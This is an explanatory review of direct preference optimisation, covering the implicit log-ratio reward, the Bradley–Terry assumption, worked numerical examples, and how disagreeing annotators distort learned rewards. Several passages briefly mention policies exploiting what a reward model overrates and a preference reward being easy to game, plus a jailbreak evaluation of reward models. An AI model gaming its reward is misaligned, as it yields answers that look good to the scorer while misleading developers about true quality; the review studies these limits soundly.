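# The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation: whether it is faithful to human preference

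## How language models are trained on human comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers had previously fitted a separate model to score answers as people would, then trained the language model to earn high scores. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed a shorter way to reach the same goal, without the scoring model. They argued that comparing the language model with a frozen copy from before training already gives a score for every answer, which is called the implicit reward. DPO takes its data, its assumption about how people choose and its objective from the two-step procedure, so an account of the implicit reward has to start there.

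### The probability of an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a longer text follows by multiplication, as the RLHF Book's *Definitions* set out. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens t₁ to tₙ:

π(y|x) = π(t₁|x) × π(t₂|x, t₁) × … × π(tₙ|x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

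The letter π stands for policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Here the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make an answer with probability 0.09. For answers of ordinary length the product is tiny. For example, 200 tokens at 0.5 each give about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Software therefore adds logarithms instead of multiplying, which gives the 200-token answer a log-probability of about −139. Since no token has a probability above 1, extra tokens can only lower the total, and a long answer is improbable however good it is. Developers disagree about whether to correct for this. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, on a family of Japanese models, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) use the plain sum over the whole answer in their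 DPO stage. In *Apertus 1.5*, on an open Swiss family, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) use a version of DPO that normalises by length.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which only predicts the next token. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that such a model continues a question instead of answering it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to answer by collecting demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, and raising the log-probability of each demonstrated answer, token by token. The prompt's tokens do not count towards the loss. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon recipe, used 9 million SFT examples containing 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27 billion contributed to training.

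Imitation limits how good a model can become, though. A demonstration contains no information about which answers are worse, and a model trained to copy people copies their mistakes at roughly the rate people make them. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes, which the model should know about but not assert in half its answers. Comparisons are also more practical, because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert one.

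A result from the Allen Institute for AI shows the ceiling more clearly. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) took a model that had already been through SFT and trained it further on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, and its performance fell. When they paired answers from the same source with worse ones and trained the model on the contrast, its performance improved, because the useful signal lay in the difference between the two answers.

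### Labelled pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

In the classic procedure, the SFT model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks one. The resulting labelled pair contains the prompt x, the preferred answer y+ and the rejected answer y−, but not how much better y+ was or why.

Researchers now often build these comparisons without human judges. Liu and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt from their own SFT model and had another model, gpt-oss-120b, score most of them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The highest-scoring answer became y+ and the lowest y−. They kept a helpfulness pair only if the better answer scored above 6 and led by at least 2 points, and they discarded any pair in which one answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other. Xu and colleagues drew answers for their fixed dataset from 24 models of very different sizes, and an AI judge rated each answer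 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used no judge. They took y+ from Qwen3 32B and y− from a model about a fiftieth of its size, assuming that the larger model is usually better. Human preference enters such data only indirectly, through the judge model's own training or the designers' choice of rule.

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how choices come about. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a true reward r*(x, y), which nobody observes, and that people choose between two answers y and y′ with probability

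P(y preferred to y′ | x) = exp(r*(x, y)) / (exp(r*(x, y)) + exp(r*(x, y′))) = σ(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. So the model allows for disagreement and error, but ties their frequency strictly to the size of the gap.

The predicted choice between two answers to a prompt depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to that prompt changes none of the predicted choices, so comparisons within a prompt cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. DPO's derivation relies on this property.

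### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The two-step procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins by fitting an explicit reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Developers usually build it from the SFT model by adding a layer that outputs a single value in place of next-token probabilities. For each labelled pair, training minimises

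−log σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−))

which is the negative log of the probability that Bradley–Terry assigns to the choice the labeller made. If the reward model puts y+ ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it puts y+ behind by 1, the loss is 1.31. Averaged over many pairs, this pushes the scores towards gaps that match how often people chose each kind of answer.

Next, the language model trains against those scores. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The objective therefore has a second term, which charges the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model π_ref, normally the SFT model it started from:

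maximise E_π(r(x, y)) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E_π denotes the average over the policy's own answers. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the policy among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, preserve variety, and prevent a collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is not symmetric, and the difference between its two directions matters throughout the argument about DPO.

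Reverse KL: KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π(log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)))

Forward KL: KL(π_ref ‖ π) = E_ref(log(π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x)))

E_ref is the average over the reference model's answers. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the reference gives a common one 99% of the time and a rare one 1%. The policy has moved to 50% each. The reverse KL is 1.61 and the forward KL is 0.64. The reverse KL is larger because half of the policy's answers are now the rare one, which the policy gives fifty times as often as the reference does. The reference rarely gives that answer, so the change in its probability has little effect on the forward average.

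RLHF uses the reverse KL, which is an average over the policy's own answers. Because the policy changes with every update, estimating this average requires fresh samples from the current policy. The forward KL would need only a fixed set of answers from the reference model.

In RLHF, the coefficient β controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. The usual implementation subtracts β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from each answer's reward. If the policy has made an answer ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, the answer loses 0.23 units of reward at β = 0.1. At β = 0.5 it loses 1.15, more than the one-unit gap at which the higher-reward answer is expected to win 73% of comparisons. In DPO, the same expression is the reward rather than a deduction from it.

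### Why direct methods appeared in 2023

RLHF worked, but few groups could run it. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), four models must be held in memory at once during PPO training: the policy, the reference, the reward model, and a value model that assigns credit to the tokens of an answer. The policy must also generate text throughout training, which is slow, and training is sensitive to its settings. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that when the DPO paper came out in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most supposedly aligned models had only been through SFT.

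Rafailov and colleagues removed most of this procedure by rewriting the RLHF objective so that the Bradley–Terry loss applies directly to the policy. Their method, DPO, keeps two models in memory, the policy and the reference, and trains on a fixed set of pairs much as SFT trains on demonstrations. It generates no new answers during training, which, as *Large Language Models* (2026) notes, removes work that PPO requires. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and matched or improved on existing methods in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

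By Lambert's account, it took until about the autumn of 2023 for people to find data and settings that worked for DPO. The models Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then prompted much more research. Dozens of variants followed, and together with DPO they make up the direct preference methods.

### Where developers use them now

Three years on, DPO is an ordinary part of published training recipes. *WildTrace* (2026) lists it with SFT and reinforcement learning as one of the key parts of modern post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining. Most of the reinforcement learning in these recipes uses verifiable rewards, a newer approach in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests, so no model of human preference is involved. Developers use DPO before that stage, after it, or without it. *Ministral 3* (2026), on a family of small models from Mistral,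 describes another arrangement, in which the pairs are produced during training.

| Model | Stages after pretraining | What decides which answer is preferred | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Size of the model that wrote it | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Ministral 3 Instruct | SFT, online DPO | A trained reward model | *Ministral 3* |
| LLM-jp-4 | SFT, DPO | An AI judge | Liu and colleagues |
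| Apertus 1.5 70B | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, online DPO | An AI judge | Xu and colleagues |

Online DPO uses the DPO loss without a fixed dataset. For Ministral 3, the current policy writes two answers to each prompt and a reward model ranks them. Mistral's developers found that this aligned the models with human preferences significantly better than offline DPO did. It also helped suppress faults such as endless answers, because any answer caught in a loop automatically counts as the rejected one. Xu and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model with online DPO alone, but at 70 billion parameters this led to short, brittle answers, so they had to run ordinary DPO first. Together, the two stages raised the larger model's average on their development benchmarks from 55.3% to 61.2%.

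Some of these recipes therefore use an explicit scorer again, to label which answer wins or to give the probability that it does. The policy still learns by widening the gap between two log-ratios, so the online version also uses the implicit reward.

Reported values of β vary widely. Liu and colleagues use 0.5, while Xu and colleagues use 0.1 online and 25 offline. The offline value is larger because of the length correction. For a 250-token answer, dividing 25 by the length gives 0.1 per unit of summed log-ratio. Values of β from different reports are therefore not comparable without knowing how each report treats length.

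Some developers do without direct methods. The Rufus-Air recipe uses SFT, then six stages of reinforcement learning, and finally RLHF. Chang and colleagues put the preference reward last because they consider it the easiest of their rewards to game and wanted to train against it as briefly as possible. Lambert, who also worked on Olmo 3, thinks DPO leads to "a good/solid model, but not to the best model", and that most laboratories have the engineering staff to get more out of other methods. This is one practitioner's judgement, and it is hard to check against practice at the largest companies, which publish little about their training. Amazon does disclose in a transparency report that it uses both DPO and PPO to learn from human preferences.

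Using a direct method on a fixed dataset saves expense, but the developer loses the chance to check the reward before the policy trains on it. With an explicit reward model, a developer can first score new answers, compare the scores with fresh human judgements, and repair or replace the model if they disagree. In DPO, the reward forms only as the policy trains. It is a ratio between two probabilities that the developer did not set out to use as a score. This raises the questions of what justifies using that ratio in place of a reward model, and whether it can be trusted to rank answers as people would.

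## How a log-probability ratio becomes a reward

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, a formula that gives the best policy for any reward. Researchers in reinforcement learning had derived it well before DPO. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to give the reward for which a given policy is best. The implicit reward follows in a few lines of algebra.

### The best policy for a given reward

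For a single prompt x and a reward r, RLHF maximises

E_π(r(x, y)) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Z(x), the partition function, is a sum over every possible answer. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

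To check that π* is the optimum, solve the formula for r and put the result into the objective. The reference terms cancel, which leaves

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy π now appears only in the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only optimal policy, and β log Z(x) is the objective's maximum value for that prompt.

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and that β = 1.

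| Answer | Reward r | π_ref | π_ref × exp(r) | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1.359 | 0.433 | −0.143 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.096 | −1.143 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 1.478 | 0.471 | 0.857 |

The products in the fourth column add up to Z ≈ 3.137, whose logarithm is about 1.143. This equals the optimal policy's average reward of 1.375 minus its KL penalty of 0.232. The reference policy has an average reward of 0.9 and no KL penalty, so its net reward is 0.9. A policy that always answered C would have a reward of 2 but a KL penalty of 1.609, for a net reward of 0.391.

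### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

In the table's last column, for example, each entry is the reward minus 1.143. The two sets of probabilities alone are enough to recover the difference between any two rewards, but not the rewards' absolute level.

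Answer A falls from 0.5 to 0.433, even though people would choose it over B 73% of the time and its reward is above 0.9, the average reward under the reference model. An answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), which C's high reward raises to 1.143. A preferred answer can therefore lose probability even when training reaches the exact solution.

The difficulty with the formula is Z(x). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens, so nobody can compute the sum, and even estimating it is expensive. But Bradley–Terry depends only on reward differences, and β log Z(x) is the same for any two answers to a prompt, so it cancels:

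P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π*(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)))

The right-hand side contains neither a reward model nor a partition function. Rafailov and colleagues show that the partition function also cancels under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from choices between two answers to rankings of several.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

Nobody knows π*, because it depends on the true reward. DPO puts the trainable policy π in its place and adjusts it until the predicted choices match the labels. Write r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for the implicit reward. The loss on a labelled pair is then

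−log σ(r̂(x, y+) − r̂(x, y−))

This is the loss for an explicit reward model, with r̂ in place of the network's output. Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. If the dataset has many labels comparing A with B and 73% favour A, the average loss on that pair is lowest when A's implicit reward is 1 higher than B's, which is the true gap.

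The gradient of the loss shows what a single training step does:

−β × σ(r̂(x, y−) − r̂(x, y+)) × (∇ log π(y+|x) − ∇ log π(y−|x))

The gradient, written ∇, is the change in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so the last factor pushes the log-probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down. A step widens the gap between the two log-probabilities, but both can still fall.

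The σ factor is a weight between 0 and 1 that is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair in the wrong order. The weight is 0.05 when the preferred answer is ahead by 3, 0.5 when the two are level, and 0.95 when the preferred answer is behind by 3. Pairs that the policy already separates well therefore have little further effect. The reference model is frozen and contributes no gradient, so it influences the step only through this weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of the method without the weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

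### Which reward DPO can recover

The DPO paper's main theorem addresses the concern that a ratio of two probabilities is a narrow kind of reward. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent, and put them in the same class, if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). In the example, the rewards (1, 0, 2) and (6, 5, 7) belong to the same class, but (2, 0, 4) does not.

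All the rewards in a class predict the same choices and share an optimal policy. Adding f(x) to the reward for each response to x multiplies every term π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) by the same factor, exp(f(x)/β), and dividing by Z(x) cancels it.

The theorem is that every class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref), provided the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives this reward.

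Each class contains only one such reward. If two policies π and π′ had implicit rewards that differed by f(x), then π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x) × exp(f(x)/β) for every answer y. Each policy's probabilities sum to 1, so the factor must be 1 and f(x) must be 0. In the example, the reward that DPO picks out is (−0.143, −1.143, 0.857).

The log-ratio form can represent every pattern of preferences that Bradley–Terry allows, as long as the policy can be any distribution. It only fixes the level of the reward for each prompt, which comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot determine. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test by which such an ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use.

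By that test, the unknown level is harmless for finding the best policy, but not for comparing answers to different prompts. C's implicit reward of 0.857 means that the policy produces C about 2.4 times as often as the reference does. An answer to another prompt, with an implicit reward of 0.5, could be better or worse than C. Explicit reward models have the same limitation when they are trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

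DPO fixes the level of the implicit reward so that β log Z(x) is already subtracted, which is a practical advantage. In RLHF, subtracting this term from the reward would leave the optimum unchanged but make the gradient estimates less noisy. Developers who use PPO have to approximate the term, often with a separately trained value model, which can itself be hard to train.

### Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward

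The subtitle of the DPO paper is *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. This is true of every language model, including bad ones. Take any policy π, compute its implicit reward r̂, and put r̂ into the formula for the optimum:

π_ref(y|x) × exp(r̂(x, y)/β) = π_ref(y|x) × π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = π(y|x)

These values already add up to 1, so the optimal policy for r̂ is π itself. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) includes this proof, which requires only that π give no probability to answers that the reference model never produces. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) has a similar result for a wider family of rewards that includes the log-ratio.

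Consider a policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. At β = 1 its implicit rewards are −1.61, 0.98 and −0.69, so B, the worst answer, gets the highest reward. The policy is still optimal for this reward under the KL penalty. A model trained on reversed labels would also be optimal for its own implicit reward, as would the untrained reference model, whose implicit reward is zero for every answer.

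The implicit reward also changes whenever the policy does. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) cautions that the identity does not mean training maximises a fixed reward. The identity is purely algebraic, so information about human preference can come only from the labels. Whether the implicit reward is faithful to that preference therefore depends on how well fitting the labels recovers the true reward.

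### The five premises

The argument that DPO produces a faithful reward and a well-behaved policy has five premises:

1. People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a true reward r* that reflects what they want.
2. The model can represent that reward, meaning that some setting of its parameters makes the implicit reward equal to r* − β log Z(x).
3. The labelled pairs cover the relevant answers, including those that the trained policy will give.
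4. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective is the behaviour people want.
5. Training reaches that optimum.

If all five hold, the implicit reward equals the true reward apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, and the policy behaves as people want. Each can fail, but not all of the failures are specific to the implicit form.

The Bradley–Terry premise is about both the pattern of people's choices and the score behind them. If labellers favour answers because they are long, the reward that best explains their choices includes a bonus for length. An explicit reward model learns from the same labels with the same loss, so it has the same error.

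The derivation needs the premise about representation because it treats the probability of every answer as freely adjustable. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it cannot produce every distribution. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that if some setting of the parameters produces the true reward, DPO with enough data finds the same policy as RLHF. Otherwise, its policy is a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data. An explicit reward model also has limited capacity, but its scores do not have to define a probability distribution over answers.

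Coverage matters because every answer has an implicit reward, but the loss depends only on the answers in the dataset. Suppose every comparison in the dataset is between A and B, and the loss is lowest when their implicit rewards differ by 1. A policy can meet this condition whether it gives a third answer, C, 1% or 90% of the time. An explicit reward model would also have to extrapolate to score C, but RLHF applies a KL penalty to the policy's own answers, which DPO on a fixed dataset does not do.

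The KL-penalised optimum balances the reward against the reference model's probabilities. If β is 2 instead of 1, the optimal policy in the example gives A 49% of the time and C only 33%, even though C has the higher reward. The reference model gave A two and a half times as often as C, and the stronger penalty preserves more of that difference. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, derive the general condition under which the optimal policy favours the lower-reward answer. They argue that DPO's derivation relies on the hidden assumption that the optimal policy gives preferred answers more probability than rejected ones, and that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives when the assumption fails.

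That conclusion goes further than the algebra supports. The partition function cancels for any reference model that gives every answer nonzero probability, and DPO and RLHF still have the same optimum at β = 2. The example does show that this optimum may not be what people want, but RLHF shares that problem.

The premise about training is the hardest to check in advance. With one label per pair, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards widens, and it never reaches a minimum. The result therefore depends on when training stops and on what the model learns from other pairs. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, point out that if people always preferred one answer, the ideal ratio between the two answers' probabilities would be infinite, and that a single person's choice is not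 evidence of such certainty. Training can also lower the probability of preferred answers by more than the optimum requires.

Reinforcement learning can also fail to reach its optimum, but that failure leaves the explicit reward model intact, so the developer can train a new policy against it. In DPO, the reward is computed from the policy and a frozen reference, so a training failure damages both the policy and the reward.

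### Four senses of "faithful"

Calling the implicit reward faithful can mean that it ranks pairs correctly, that it measures the strength of a preference, that true quality improves when a developer increases the reward, or that the reward agrees with what the model generates. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

Ranking is the easiest to test. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy, which is how often the preferred answer has the higher reward in labelled pairs that the model did not train on. A tie counts as half. This measure works for both implicit and explicit rewards. It ignores the size of the gap between the two answers' rewards, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5.

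A reward is faithful to the strength of preferences if the gaps between its values match how often people choose the better answer. An error in the scale of the rewards changes how the model behaves, but no ranking test can detect it. For example, doubling the rewards in the example to (2, 0, 4) preserves every ranking, but at β = 1 it moves the optimal policy from (0.433, 0.096, 0.471) to (0.248, 0.020, 0.732). Halving β and keeping the old rewards would have the same effect.

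The strength of a preference can be measured only because people choose inconsistently. Skalse and colleagues show that choices with Bradley–Terry noise reveal the size of the reward gaps between answers, while perfectly consistent choices would reveal only the order. Their result assumes unlimited data, with many judgements of every pair. According to Chen and colleagues, the vast majority of preference datasets either have a single rater or report only which answer won. With such data, the model has to infer the strength of a preference from similar pairs elsewhere in the dataset.

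A developer who trains or selects answers for a higher reward needs true quality to rise with it. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot establish this. In its example, the true reward depends on one feature of an answer, while the learned reward also gives credit for two irrelevant features. A developer corrects the learned reward by removing the credit for one of them. The proof compares four cases that differ only in the reference model. The rewards and test answers are the same in all four, so the benchmark scores are too. Yet after optimisation, the correction raises the true reward in two cases and lowers it in the other two.

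The explanation is how features correlate in the reference model's answers. Suppose the irrelevant feature is length. If the reference model's longer answers tend to be more accurate, removing a bonus for length makes the optimised policy less accurate. The same correction helps when a model's longer answers tend to be less accurate. This result also applies to DPO when a developer corrects the implicit reward in this way. As a remedy, *Reward Bias Substitution* proposes measuring true quality on the answers that the optimised policies produce.

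Chen and colleagues distinguish reward accuracy (how often the preferred answer has the higher log-ratio) from ranking accuracy (how often the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability). They consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because users receive samples from the policy, not from the ratio. Even ranking accuracy is an uncertain guide to quality. In their experiments, it rose together with the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model's answers win against another model's, while the policy was close to its reference. Once the policy had moved far away, the two moved in opposite directions.

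Razin and colleagues found that a model's implicit reward can rank correct answers above incorrect ones even when the model fails to generate correct answers. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs that each contained a correct cycle and an incorrect ordering of the same points. On new networks, its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. But the model generated no correct cycles, even for the networks in its training data.

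Their theorem explains how this can happen. A policy can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With a margin of 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model gave a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model could still give one only about twice in 100 million.

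Such a model would be useful for checking answers but nearly useless for producing them. This kind of disagreement would remain even if the implicit reward recovered the true reward exactly. In the three-answer example at β = 2, the implicit reward gets every ranking and gap right, but the policy still gives A more often than C.

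## Whether pairwise labels capture what people want

DPO's first premise is that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and reveal what they want. This premise can be false even if training fits the labels perfectly. Any gap between what people want and what the labels record affects explicit reward models as much as DPO.

A label records which of two answers one person chose on one occasion, and that person may have misread an answer, missed an error or guessed. In *RLTHF* (2025), a trained model's choices differed from 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, and from 20% of those in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. After the researchers reversed all of these labels, DPO improved more over the SFT model than it had with the original labels. The reversals probably corrected more labels than they spoiled, but this does not mean that a quarter of the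 original labels were wrong.

### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out assumptions about annotators that lead to the Bradley-Terry model. They assume that each answer has a fixed value that is the same for everyone. An annotator perceives each answer's value plus a personal bias, and picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between the annotator's biases for the two answers follows a logistic distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails.

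On this account, all disagreement is noise around a shared reward. The model also rules out cyclic preferences. Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, even though each person's ranking is consistent. As *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out, no reward that gives each answer a single number can reproduce this cycle. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts a 50% chance of either answer being preferred in every pair. A single person can also have cyclic preferences, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, explains by different attributes dominating different comparisons.

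AI judges also violate the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of this condition for every model and dataset it tested, and random noise around a single ordering could not explain them. The problem concerns judges that compare answers directly, since a judge that scores each answer separately, as in the LLM-jp-4 recipe, cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

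### When people want different things

Suppose 51% of annotators slightly prefer answer A, valuing it at 1 and answer B at 0.9. The other 49% strongly prefer B, valuing it at 1 and A at 0. Every annotator always picks the answer they prefer.

| | Share of annotators | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly prefer A | 51% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Strongly prefer B | 49% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.51 | 0.95 |

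A wins 51% of comparisons, so the fitted reward is higher for A than for B by log(0.51/0.49) ≈ 0.04, although B is far better on average. DPO divides this small gap by β. At β = 0.1, if the reference model gives each answer half the time, the optimal policy gives A 60% of the time. Training lowers the average value of an answer from 0.73 to 0.69.

The mistake occurs because the annotators choose consistently. If each person chose with Bradley–Terry noise, the first group would pick A 52% of the time and the second group 27%. A would then win only 40% of comparisons, and the fitted reward would put B ahead by 0.41, close to the true average gap of 0.44. Without that noise, the labels don't record how strongly people prefer one response to the other. *ResponseRank* (2025) therefore trains on an additional signal of preference strength, and its loss reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss for comparisons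 without that signal.

Even with noisy choices, the standard fit gives too little weight to people with strong preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, consider a population in which 70% of people value an option 1 unit above the alternative and 30% value it far below. The fitted reward favours the option however much the 30% dislike it, because people who already reject it nearly every time cannot reject it much more often. They show that the fit weights each person by the variance of their choices when rewards are linear in an answer's features and feature differences are normally distributed.

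The proposed remedy replaces the logarithmic loss with a count of the pairs the reward orders correctly. In simulations with artificial personas based on real people, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The method's guarantee assumes that individual values are distributed symmetrically around the average and that choices are noisy. Neither assumption holds in the two-group example, where this method would also put A first.

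### Hidden context and Borda counting

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats such disagreement as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, instructions, mood, and knowledge that the model lacks.

When labels depend on hidden context (information the reward model doesn't see), Bradley–Terry fitting provably ranks answers by Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a reward that can take any value. The result also holds for DPO's implicit reward if the policy can be any distribution.

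Borda counting can overrule a majority. Suppose that 51% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 99% prefer B to C. A wins 55.5% of its comparisons on average and B wins 74%, so B gets the higher reward. Without C in the dataset, A would get the higher reward. An annotator who likes A best can help it by falsely choosing C over B, which lowers B's average. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda counting is known to create this incentive.

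When pairs are not chosen uniformly, the fitted reward depends on how often each pair appears. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the fit minimises the average KL divergence between recorded and predicted choices, with each pair weighted by its frequency. If no reward can match every pair, the fit loses accuracy on the rare ones.

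Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with an imagined chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the grant. Fitting to numerical ratings would recover the average value, which favours mentioning it. No method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, but the Bradley–Terry fit recovers it when the variation due to hidden context is independent and identically distributed across answers, apart from some unusual distributions.

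Annotators labelled one part of HH-RLHF for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, but a reward model trained on both parts gets no indication of which instruction applied. In a test on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give a harmful answer, a reward model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one for 52.4% of prompts. The rate was 3.7% with harmlessness labels and 25.1% with both.

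As a remedy, they trained a reward model to output a distribution of scores for each answer. Ranking answers by a score near the bottom of the distribution cut the rate to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary combined model. The implicit reward cannot directly be used this way, because a policy and its reference give only one log-ratio for each answer.

### How far average utility can fall short

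Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst that disagreement can do. They assume that each person values answers between 0 and 1 and chooses with Bradley–Terry noise around their own values. A number k sets how consistent the choices are: a person who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first with probability σ(k), which is 73% for k = 1 and 99.3% for k = 5. (Gölz and colleagues write β for k, but it is unrelated to the β in DPO.)

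A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, for the worst possible population and unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half of the achievable utility. If each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵏ)/(1 − e⁻ᵏ)

This is 1.08 for k = 1, 2.53 for k = 5 and 5.00 for k = 10. The proof uses an example with a small minority who value only one answer and a majority who slightly prefer all the others to it. The group sizes are chosen so that every pair of answers splits people evenly. Each label is then equally likely to favour either answer, so no method can tell which answer the minority cares about.

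Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit, while RLHF and DPO do worse. It looks for a policy whose answers win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy within the same KL distance of the reference, and it does this without fitting a reward.

| Method | Distortion with no KL limit, for large k | Distortion with a KL limit, for large k |
|---|---|---|
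| Nash learning | about k/2 | about k/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about k, at most of order k² | at least exponential in k, and unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |

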